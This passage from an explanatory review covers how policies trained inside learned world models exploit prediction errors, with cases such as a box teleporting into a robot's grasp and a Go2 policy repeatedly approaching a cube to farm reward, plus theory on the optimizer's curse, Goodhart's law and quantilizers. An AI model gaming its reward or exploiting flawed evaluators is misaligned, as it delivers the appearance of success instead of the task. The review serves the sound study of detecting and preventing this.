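Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, applied the idea behind the 2018 VizDoom experiment to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a large open world. Their program, Dreamer 4, had to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in three phases:

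1. Train one network to compress video frames and another to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's action. Together they have two billion parameters.
2. Train the system to imitate what players did in each of 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe, and to predict when a task earns its reward.
3. Freeze the world model and improve the policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts, each of which starts from a recorded scene.

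Several features of the design make it harder for the policy to exploit the frozen model. Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the imitation policy of phase 2. The learning rule uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a prediction that is far too high gets no extra weight. In phase 2, the world model does not learn from the half of the recordings that show players completing a task, because they would make its predictions too optimistic. The world model also receives no information about the policy's task. Otherwise it might learn that players looking for a diamond tend to find one, and predict a diamond whatever the policy did.

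The team then tested the policy in 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game. The policy made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. No earlier program had learned to obtain diamonds from recordings alone.

To test Dreamer 4's world model, a person played inside it and attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model has only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and inventory items sometimes changed into something else. A policy rewarded for having a certain item could benefit from such changes, though they hardly matter to a person building a wall.

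### Why a convincing prediction can be wrong

In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of a predicted video. A video is temporally coherent if each frame follows smoothly from the one before, and consistent with a world state if the whole sequence could have come from objects that keep their identity and obey physical and causal constraints. For example, a video of a box gliding one centimetre per frame towards a hand that never touches it is temporally coherent but not consistent with a world state, because a real box would not move that way without contact.

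Researchers use the word "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but depart from the real dynamics. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, distinguish three types by where they arise:

- In perceptual hallucination, the network misdraws the scene before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from its training data.
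- In action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. To detect this, one can shuffle the actions among the recordings and check whether the prediction error rises.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, the rollout drifts into impossible events, such as a ball in the video game Pong that teleports back into play after a point.

A world model that ignores actions can reward a policy for doing the wrong thing. In one example from *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a robot's actions fail to lift and empty a cup in a physics simulator, but the world model predicts that the same actions succeed. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls exploitation of such errors the central risk of training policies in learned environments.

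### A box that moved by itself

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies for three real robots entirely inside learned models. One of the robots, the Unitree G1 humanoid, had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table.

The team first recorded 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the robot and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters to predict its camera images. They used a reward model to judge whether each predicted image looked like part of a successful demonstration. The policy started from scratch, without the imitation policy that kept Dreamer 4 close to human behaviour. Each rollout lasted 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds, with no real images after the start to correct the model's predictions.

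Reinforcement learning produced two behaviors that exploited errors in the world model. In one, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it, pulled by what the team calls an "invisible force". A likely cause is that a hand in a lifting pose usually holds a box in the recordings. A network that has learned this association can move the box to match the pose, producing an image that the reward model scores as a success.

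The team ran these exploiting policies on the real robot, where the box could not come to the hand by itself, and added the recordings to the training data. They did this seven times, collecting 0.19 to 1.00 hours of data per round and 4.4 hours in total, about a fifth of the final dataset. After each round, they took the model trained on the play data, fine-tuned it on everything collected so far, and trained a new reward model.

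The team also searched for errors by hand. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot inside the world model, and the team collected more real data wherever the predictions looked wrong.

One policy in these experiments learned to exploit its reward rather than the world model, which is called reward hacking. It controlled a second robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, that had to push a cube into a goal. The robot earned a small reward for images that resembled the task and a larger one for reaching the goal. The policy learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting the small reward each time.

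### How much the correction helped

In the team's comparison images, the corrected G1 model no longer moves the box in either of the two situations. A policy trained in the final model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, and a policy that only imitated demonstrations lifted it in 7 of 10. The paper reports no real-robot results for a policy trained in the uncorrected model, so its results show that the finished system works but not how much of its success came from the seven rounds of correction. They also don't show whether the model still had errors that the search had not found.

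*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) compared a policy trained in a world model with one trained in a repaired version of the same model. To make the repair, the researchers used a simulator to generate examples of how different actions from the same state lead to different outcomes, and corrected the model with them. Each policy then ran 50 real trials in each of four scenes. Both faced the same object placements in random order, and the operator did not know which policy was running. The policy trained in the repaired model succeeded in 76.5 per cent of trials overall, compared with 46.0 per cent for the other. The gain was largest in a two-step task with a cup and a banana, from 14 to 62 per cent, and smallest in a task where the original policy already did well, from 70 to 86 per cent.

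Correcting a model once may not be enough, because the planner can find other errors in the corrected model. Sommer and Schilling trained a neural network to improve plans inside a frozen world model in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). In a task where a simulated arm moves a cube, the network found plans in which the cube became "magically" attached to the arm. Adding a round of data from the planner's failures in the actual environment raised its success rate, from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent in one comparison. Sommer and Schilling do not establish when exploitation will recur.

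The planner uses only 9 rollouts per decision, while the cross-entropy method needs 9,000. Using fewer rollouts does not prevent it from exploiting the model's errors, because it already searched during training for changes that the frozen model scores highly.

*PlayWorld* (2026) reports mixed results from fine-tuning policies inside video models. In several runs with weaker models, the policy partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high predicted rewards. The researchers still found hallucinations less harmful than one might expect. Policies also got worse when fine-tuned for too long, so the researchers advise using real trials to decide when to stop early.

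### When a failed trial is dangerous

Amigo and colleagues describe their method as a safe proxy for training on a real robot, without the risk of damaged hardware or unsafe behaviour. The training itself avoids these risks, but to correct the world model, someone must deliberately run the robot with policies that rely on false predictions. This was probably harmless for the G1, since closing a hand on empty air does no damage. At 6.4 seconds each, about 2,500 attempts fit into 4.4 hours.

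The error about the ford in the earlier examples would be harder to correct. Suppose the 95 per cent estimate comes from 20 recorded crossings, of which 19 succeeded, and the true chance is 40 per cent. The planner will prefer the road once its estimate falls below 81 per cent. With average luck this takes seven more crossings, and about four of those trucks get stuck. If the trucks carried passengers, nobody could collect the data this way.

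*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a real accident of this sort, in which a robotaxi did not model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person. The car acted on a wrong model, though no search had found the error. Engineers can stage such an event with a dummy or in a simulator, but only after someone has thought of it. The search in the G1 procedure finds errors nobody had thought of, and a team could keep that advantage by having people inspect the rollouts that exploit these errors before any robot runs them.

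### Lowering the reward for suspect predictions

A program can also leave the world model unchanged and give less weight to rollouts that seem unreliable. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a general-purpose robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions as input. Its world model predicts eight frames at a time. A separate network, the hallucination model, takes these frames and the actions that led to them and outputs a score H between 0 and 1, where 1 is the least reliable.

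To train this network, they had the world model predict the outcome of recorded actions and compared the result with what had really happened. The target score combines four measures: the similarity of visual features, the agreement in depth, the agreement in motion, and the quality of the image. When the policy trains in the world model, its reward R becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH) R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on two tasks with a real G1, placing a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. WoVR is an earlier method that also trains policies in a world model:

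| Policy | LIBERO success | Real successes, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| before training in the world model | 48.7% | 27 |
| WoVR | 60.9% | 29 |
| HaWMPO | 63.7% | 32 |

Most of the gain in simulation came from training in a world model at all, and WoVR achieved that gain too. For the simulated comparison, Chen and colleagues ran WoVR without updating its world model along with the policy, which may understate its performance. The real-world results differ by only a few trials, and they call them preliminary. They chose α separately for each group of tasks. For one group, the success rate is 61.6 per cent in the main results but 66.2 per cent in the analysis of α, for the setting they say they chose.

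The formula trains the policy to prefer believable successes to suspicious ones, but also to prefer suspicious successes to failures. With α = 0.3, the value Chen and colleagues preferred for two of the three groups, a completely hallucinated success keeps 70 per cent of its reward, while a realistic failure earns nothing. MOPO instead subtracts its penalty, so a suspicious success can be worth less than a failure. The hallucination model can also be wrong, and Chen and colleagues note that its score is only a proxy for physical validity.

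### Collecting data where the model is likely to fail

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data, so a program should be able to predict where it will happen and collect data there. They trained a model of the Dreamer 4 type, with 350 million parameters, on 200 simulated tasks and measured three warning signs:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the network decodes it into an image and compresses it again
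- how much the prediction shifts while the network is still refining it
- how much predictions differ when the network starts from different random noise

They divided each sign by the normal amount of motion in the task, because busy scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each sign correlated with rollout error at about 0.80.

They then turned the warning sign into a goal. The program tried out possible action sequences in the model, picked the one with the highest predicted hallucination and carried it out in the simulator. This is the opposite of pessimism, which keeps a policy away from such places. Fifty episodes per task gave the following results on ten tasks the model had never seen. Prediction quality is in decibels, relative to simply repeating the last frame, and the score runs from 0 to 1:

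| Extra data | Prediction quality | Score when planning with the model |
|---|---|---|
| none | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| actions with high predicted hallucination | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| a trained expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |

Targeted collection closed more than half the gap to expert and human data. Random actions made the predicted images far more accurate but the planner worse. This resembles the objective mismatch that Lambert's team described in 2020, though these scores come from only three episodes per task.

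All the experiments took place in simulation. The warning signs were also tested on recorded behaviour rather than on policies that were searching for the model's errors. Such policies could find errors that the warning signs miss. Deliberately sending a real robot where the model is least reliable carries the same risks as running a policy that exploits the model's errors.

### Asking people which prediction looks real

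RENEW, by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, needs no new trials. A person looks at two predicted transitions and chooses the more realistic one. The method is based on the observation that most people can immediately see that a box should not fly into a hand, even if they could not operate the robot.

The wording of the question can change which run people choose when they compare predicted runs. Suppose one run crosses a maze in seven steps and another does it in three by passing through a wall. People asked which run is more realistic will choose the long one, but if they are asked which is better at the task, they may choose the short one, which would reinforce the exploit.

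The answers train the world model directly. If it gives transition A the probability p and transition B the probability q, the method takes

p / (p + q)

as the predicted chance that a person prefers A. Suppose a player walks into a wall, and the model gives a probability of 0.2 to staying put and 0.6 to passing through. The predicted chance that a person calls staying put more realistic is then 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 per cent. When the person does choose it, training shifts probability from passing through the wall to staying put.

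To save questions, RENEW asks mostly about states where an ensemble of models disagrees. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared this with asking about random states, using 1,600 answers each. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly:

| Maze | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
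| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the two larger mazes, the difference between the methods is within the margin of error. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, random questions made the model worse, whereas RENEW improved it.

A program with access to the true dynamics gave all the answers, without mistakes, and no people took part. Learning a model from scratch this way took about a million answers to match or beat learning from 1,000 recorded transitions, so the method is more useful for repairing models than for training them. The maze experiment measured prediction errors and the model's uncertainty, but didn't test whether a planner could still exploit the remaining errors. In a 20 × 20 maze, a model with 94.9 per cent accuracy can still get dozens of transitions wrong, and a planner can exploit even one that offers a useful shortcut through a wall.

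The method also depends on people being able to see the errors. A flying box is obvious, but few people could tell from a short video that a predicted floor has slightly too much grip. RENEW collects human feedback where the models in its ensemble disagree, so it will rarely collect feedback on an error that they all share.

### Small gaps on Acrobot

Not every planner noticeably exploits its model. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that uses a trained policy to propose an action sequence at every step. The planner makes five slightly different versions of the sequence and makes one small adjustment to each to raise its predicted return. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the new observation.

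Researchers checked for model exploitation on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the predicted returns differed little from the actual ones, and the researchers concluded that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning prevent it.

Both explanations fit the earlier evidence on compounding errors and replanning. The planner looked only 15 steps ahead, compared with 64 in the rollouts that trained the G1's policy. Its search was also weak, making 75 model evaluations per decision compared with 120,000 for an older planner in the same study, and it stayed close to what the policy would have done without it. The model kept receiving new data from the environment during training.

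The test covers one task, and Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that models of other environments may be less accurate. Acrobot is also hard for this version of the planner, which averaged 147 out of 1,000 points. A model trained on few high rewards may seldom predict them, which alone could keep the gap small.

In the same study, however, another version of the planner performed worse in some environments when it looked further ahead or adjusted the plan more often, possibly because the model was inaccurate over longer horizons. On a task in the study where a simulated dog has to run, a related method overestimated the value of its actions early in training and underestimated it at the end. Episodes with larger errors in estimated value tended to earn lower returns, both with this planner and with a stronger sampling search.

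## Does more search against a wrong model make things worse? Theory from 2006 to 2026

Dream-MPC's predictions on Acrobot were close to the actual returns, but the planner searched very little. A planner that compares more plans is more likely to find one whose return the model overestimates, but also more likely to find one with a high actual return. Whether extra search helps or hurts depends on how often the model makes very large errors and whether those errors fall mainly on bad plans.

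### The optimizer's curse

In the earlier example of ten equally good routes, the planner almost always expected too much of the route it picked, although the model's errors averaged zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, prove that this happens generally. Let vᵢ be the true value of plan i and eᵢ the model's estimate of it. Suppose plan w has the highest estimate and plan b has the highest true value. Then

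e_w − v_w ≥ e_w − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b

The first step holds because v_b ≥ v_w, and the second because e_w ≥ e_b. Which plan is b doesn't depend on the estimates, so if every estimate is right on average, the expected value of e_b − v_b is zero. The winner's estimate is therefore, on average, either too high or exactly right.

If three plans are all worth 0 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten plans it averages 1.54. The overestimate shrinks when the plans' true values differ, because the planner then picks the best plan more often. For plans worth −1, 0 and 1, it picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed.

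Errors that plans share do less harm. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, the planner still chooses the same plan.

A planner whose chosen plan turns out worse than predicted has not necessarily chosen badly. If ten routes are equally good, it loses nothing by picking the one the model overestimates most. To see whether more search helps, suppose that each plan's true value and the model's error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prediction is their sum, with a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 predictions averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. On average, half of any prediction comes from the true value and half from the error, so the chosen plan's true value averages 1.77.

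| Plans compared | Predicted value of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between prediction and outcome grows with every row, but the outcome also improves. This holds even for a much worse model. If the errors vary three times as much as the true values, the winner's true value is only a tenth of its predicted value, but it still rises from about 0.8 with 100 plans to about 1.0 with 1,000.

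Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value one would have expected without it. In this example, that means halving every prediction, which removes the disappointment without changing the choice. The correction can change the choice if the model's predictions are less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose it predicts 4 for one plan, with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and 2 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correction reduces the first prediction to a fifth of its value, 0.8, and the second to four fifths, 1.6, so the planner chooses the second plan.

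This has much the same effect as the uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning. It removes the curse if the assumed probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where they are supposed to come from. For a learned world model, we would have to know how large its errors are on plans that nobody has tried.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, meaning very large errors are extremely rare. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often, because the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

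Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the tail of the error can decide whether selecting for a high score does any good. They had in mind language models trained on human feedback, in which a learned reward model scores the answers, but the argument covers any score U = V + X that adds an error X to a true value V. They look at all options with a score of at least t and ask what happens to their average true value as t rises. If V and X are independent, they prove two results:

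- If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value eventually falls back to what it would be without any selection.
- If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

To see why, suppose a plan scores 10 and true values are standard normal. If the errors are also standard normal, the score most likely comes from a plan worth about 5 with an error of about 5, because two fairly large draws are much more likely than one enormous one. If the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the score is about 20,000 times as likely to come from an average plan, worth 0, with an error of 10 as from one worth 5 with an error of 5.

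Heavy tails also weaken the common safeguard of penalizing a policy for moving away from a trusted one, as Dreamer 4 does with its imitation policy. Researchers often measure the distance by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same behaviour. Suppose the trusted policy hits an error worth 10,000 points once in 10,000 runs. A new policy that hits it once in 1,000 runs has a predicted return 9 points higher, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001. Kwa and colleagues prove that when predicted returns are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any predicted return while keeping the divergence as small as one likes.

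They examined two reward models for language and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. They did not test world models, and errors in planning can be enormous. In the edge-of-reach experiments, the critic's values rose above 10 billion.

In the heavy-tailed case, the search ends up no better or worse than a random choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the strong form, optimizing the measure further harms the true goal.

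### Errors that depend on the plan

Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably fails in practice, and they give an example in which unbiased, light-tailed errors still spoil the selection. True values are standard normal. The score is exactly right for options worth less than −1 or more than 1, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for everything in between. A moderately selective search does well, because options that score at least 1 are worth 0.74 on average. But the average falls to 0.57 for options that score at least 2, and to 0.34 for those that score at least 3, because the highest scores belong mostly to options worth between −1 and 1 that happened to get large positive errors.

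In this example, the average falls to about 0.3 and then climbs slowly towards 1, because the middling options closest to 1 need the least luck. Kwa and colleagues state that it falls to 0 in the limit, but their main point still holds, since selection here never produces the unlimited gains that independent errors would allow. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence and finds that even a light-tailed error can then make optimization harmful.

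Plans that exploit model errors are a clear case of dependence, because the model's largest errors are on plans that fail. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits an error. The model predicts a value of 10 for each such plan, but the plan fails when carried out and is worth 0. The model's predictions are exactly right for all other plans, whose values are standard normal.

| Plans compared | Chance that an exploiting plan wins | Predicted value of the winner | True value of the winner |
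|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

This model is right about 99.9 per cent of plans. It gives the planner better results than the noisy model in the first table when there are ten candidates, but it is useless when there are 10,000. The best amount of search depends on how rare it is for a plan to exploit the model's errors, and the planner can't learn this from the model's predictions. An optimal classical planner, like the one that returned the three-step delivery, corresponds to the last row.

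### Exact search in machine translation

In 2019, researchers measured the effect of making a neural translation program's search perfect without changing its model. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the search looks for the translation with the highest total probability. The search can exploit the model's errors as a planner can, even though the model describes translations instead of a physical world.

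Such programs normally use beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote an exact search. Every added word lowers the total probability, so once their program had one complete translation, it could drop every partial translation that was already less probable. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences and compared the German output with human translations, using the standard BLEU score:

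| Search | Quality (BLEU) | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| greedy, one word at a time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search worked because it usually failed to find these empty translations. Searching more widely with a beam of 10 gave better results than greedy search, but quality fell with large beams because the translations became too short.

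Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to prevent the error by constraining the length of the translations. When they required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many were only slightly longer than the minimum. When they instead fixed the length to that of the beam search's translation, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 on the part of the test set they used. The harm had come from the model's bias toward short translations, and with length fixed, finding more probable translations made no difference to quality.

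*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the preference for empty translations to label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the probability of each correct word by about five percentage points. If a model would otherwise be certain of every word, a 40-word translation gets a probability of only 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent. An empty translation contains only the marker that ends the sentence, so its probability is lowered just once.

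### Larger searches in visual world models

Several studies from late 2026 looked for the same effect in robot planners that predict compressed images. In these planners, a plan's score is the distance between the outcome the model predicts and an image of the goal, so lower scores are better.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, followed a planner that improves its plans by gradient descent, changing each action slightly in whatever direction lowers the predicted cost. The task was to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. At 720 points along the way, they reset the simulator to the same state, carried out the plan after different numbers of steps, and measured how far the robot ended from its current subgoal in the model's compressed space:

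| Gradient steps | Actual distance from the subgoal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The predicted distance fell throughout, while the gap between predicted and actual distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7. Nearly all the improvement came in the first ten steps, and the last 60 made the outcome slightly worse, though exact search had harmed the translations much more.

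Liu and colleagues explain that the predicted cost is the true cost minus the model's optimism. A change to the plan can therefore lower the predicted cost by improving the plan or by increasing the optimism, and gradient descent does both. They also tested whether the model could pick the best of eight finished plans. It did so 12.0 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when gradient search had already optimized the plans for low predicted cost, and 27.0 per cent of the time when the plans were recorded action sequences. When a separate network proposed 100 plans and the model only chose among them, the actual distance fell to 20.2.

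In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked why planners fail. For each failed task, they took a plan known to work and scored it with the model. If this plan scored better than every plan the planner had recorded, the search had missed it, and more search might help. If one of the failing plans scored better, the fault was in the scoring.

On PushT, where a pusher moves a T-shaped block, the known solution had the better score in 29 of 34 failures with one model and in 23 of 28 with another. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had the better score. The Metaworld cost function worked well with real outcomes, ranking a real success above a real failure 94 per cent of the time. When it used predicted outcomes, it ranked the success higher only 54 per cent of the time.

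Searching four times as hard brought real outcomes closer to the goal only where the search had been at fault, and the improvement was clear for only one model. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging the 30 most relevant recorded demonstrations without using the model solved 127, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. When Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of the PushT models, the failures on PushT also became scoring failures, so extra search can help or hurt on the same task depending on the model.

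They also give a bound. If the model's errors are independent of the true costs and light-tailed with a typical size σ, choosing the best-scoring of N fixed plans costs at most

2σ √(2 ln N)

more on average than choosing the truly best one. The bound rises very slowly. Going from 9,000 plans to 36,000 raises it by about 7 per cent, while making the errors half as large halves it. But the search in these planners is adaptive, with each batch of plans resembling the best of the last, so Jia and colleagues use the bound as a prediction and not as a guarantee.

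Other papers found large gains from searching harder with an imperfect score. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a wider search raised the success rate of a single plan on PushT from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent. Extra search often made little difference, however. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) describes a method that sets the amount of search for each task. The method used 30 per cent of the full search budget on average, and in 14 of 16 cases it matched the full budget's performance to within two percentage points or beat it.

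Studies of this kind classify failures differently. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts both missing a good plan and returning one that the model overrates as search failures, on the grounds that another planner using the same model could have avoided either mistake. Jia and colleagues would call the second a scoring failure.

### A misranked pair almost always exists

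These experiments tested particular models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether any imperfect model can be safe for every comparison a planner might make. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies such that the world gives the first a higher return and the model gives the second a higher return. The main theorem has three conditions:

- The returns of the policies under consideration are not all equal, in the model or in the world.
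- The model and the world do not already rank all the policies identically.
- The set of policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in its action probabilities.

Under these conditions, a misranked pair must exist. The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in the model and lowers it in the world, the policies before and after the change are a misranked pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the two returns always rise and fall together there. The return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement extends from the subset to all policies, and the model ranks every policy correctly.

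Restricting the planner to good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose returns are within any fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is.

The theorem does not predict that planning will fail. Suppose a truck must choose between a motorway and a back road at each of two junctions. In the model, the motorway adds 2 to the return at the first junction and 1 at the second, while in the world it adds 1 at the first and 2 at the second. The motorway is the better choice at both junctions either way, so a planner using the wrong model still chooses correctly.

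| Where the truck takes the motorway | Return in the model | Return in the world |
|---|---|---|
| first junction only | 2 | 1 |
| second junction only | 1 | 2 |
| both junctions | 3 | 3 |

The model ranks the first two policies wrongly, so it is exploitable. But a planner that searches all the policies takes the motorway at both junctions, which is also the best choice in the real world. A weaker search that compared only the first two would choose the wrong one. The theorem establishes that a misranked pair exists. Whether an optimizer chooses the worse policy depends on the model's particular errors and on the search.

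The theorem also doesn't apply to a classical planner that compares a finite number of action sequences, because a finite set contains no open subset. Such a set can easily contain a misranked pair, as the truck's flawed deliveries show, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

### The link to reward hacking

The definition copies one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking, but not the reverse. If a world model misranks two policies, one can write a second reward function that misranks the same two policies in the true environment. This function rewards each action in each state by how much more often the worse policy takes it there than the better one does, so the worse policy scores higher.

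The reverse is not always true. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a blue one, whatever state the program is in. Switching between them reverses the ranking of a policy that always presses red and a policy that always presses blue. But if the reward function stays the same, no mistake about what the buttons do can change the ranking, because the reward depends only on which button the program presses.

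The recipe requires knowing the two policies and which one is really better, so it doesn't turn a method for preventing reward hacking into one for repairing world models.

The results also differ for finite sets of policies. Skalse's team had proved that, with a few exceptions, one can always find a reward function that ranks such a set differently from the true one without reversing any pair, for instance by treating two unequal policies as ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no such guarantee holds for models, and concludes that exploitation persists in finite sets. Its counterexample supports a weaker claim, because it consists of three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, which leaves no alternative ranking to find and no exploitation.

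### The safe horizon

Many misranked pairs differ too little to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a pair only if the world prefers one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. It then derives the longest effective horizon at which no such pair can exist. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and δ is the model's largest one-step error, as in the simulation lemma, this safe horizon is

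H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

For a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Extending the safe horizon about tenfold therefore requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate.

The derivation is short. If two policies swap places by more than ε each way, the model's errors on the two returns must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. A tight version of the simulation lemma limits the error on any policy to

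h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

where h is the effective horizon. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, exactly the tolerance.

The required accuracy rises steeply with the horizon partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the possible return grows. One point is 9 per cent of the highest possible return at 11 steps but only 1 per cent at 101. If the designer instead accepts an error of 10 per cent of the highest return, the same limit allows about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001. The horizon then grows roughly in proportion to the model's accuracy.

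Within the safe horizon, the guarantee holds however hard the planner searches. It doesn't count pairs of policies where the model rates the worse policy only slightly higher, so the planner's loss can exceed ε. The limit on the model's errors still keeps that loss at or below 2ε.

Any longer horizon would be unsafe for some model with the same δ. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks. Setting A never breaks it and setting B breaks it with a probability of 0.01 per step, but the model swaps the two, so the planner chooses B. At an effective horizon of 11, A is worth 11 and B is worth 10, so the planner loses 1. It loses more at any longer horizon.

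Most models are not wrong in such an unfortunate way. In two small examples with γ = 0.9 and very inaccurate models, the guaranteed limits were 8.79 and 8.52, while the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, and like the simulation lemma it requires knowing the model's largest error anywhere, which is hard to measure. It supports Jiang and colleagues' advice to plan less far ahead with a poor model, but it doesn't show how far ahead a real robot should plan.

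### Quantilizers

If the best-scoring plan is the one most likely to exploit an error, a planner could choose a plan that is good but not the best. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, worked out a precise way to do this, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her method, called a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what a human would do. It ranks these actions by predicted value and picks at random from the top fraction q.

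*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the guarantee. A quantilizer discards a share 1 − q of the trusted distribution's probability and scales up the rest by 1/q, so it chooses no action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, whatever hidden harm each action does. The factor is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. Taylor proved that if hidden effects can only make things worse, no other strategy gives a better guarantee.

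The earlier example, in which one plan in 1,000 exploits an error, shows how this works. Suppose the trusted distribution is the whole set of plans:

| Share of top plans, q | Chance of an exploiting plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.00 |

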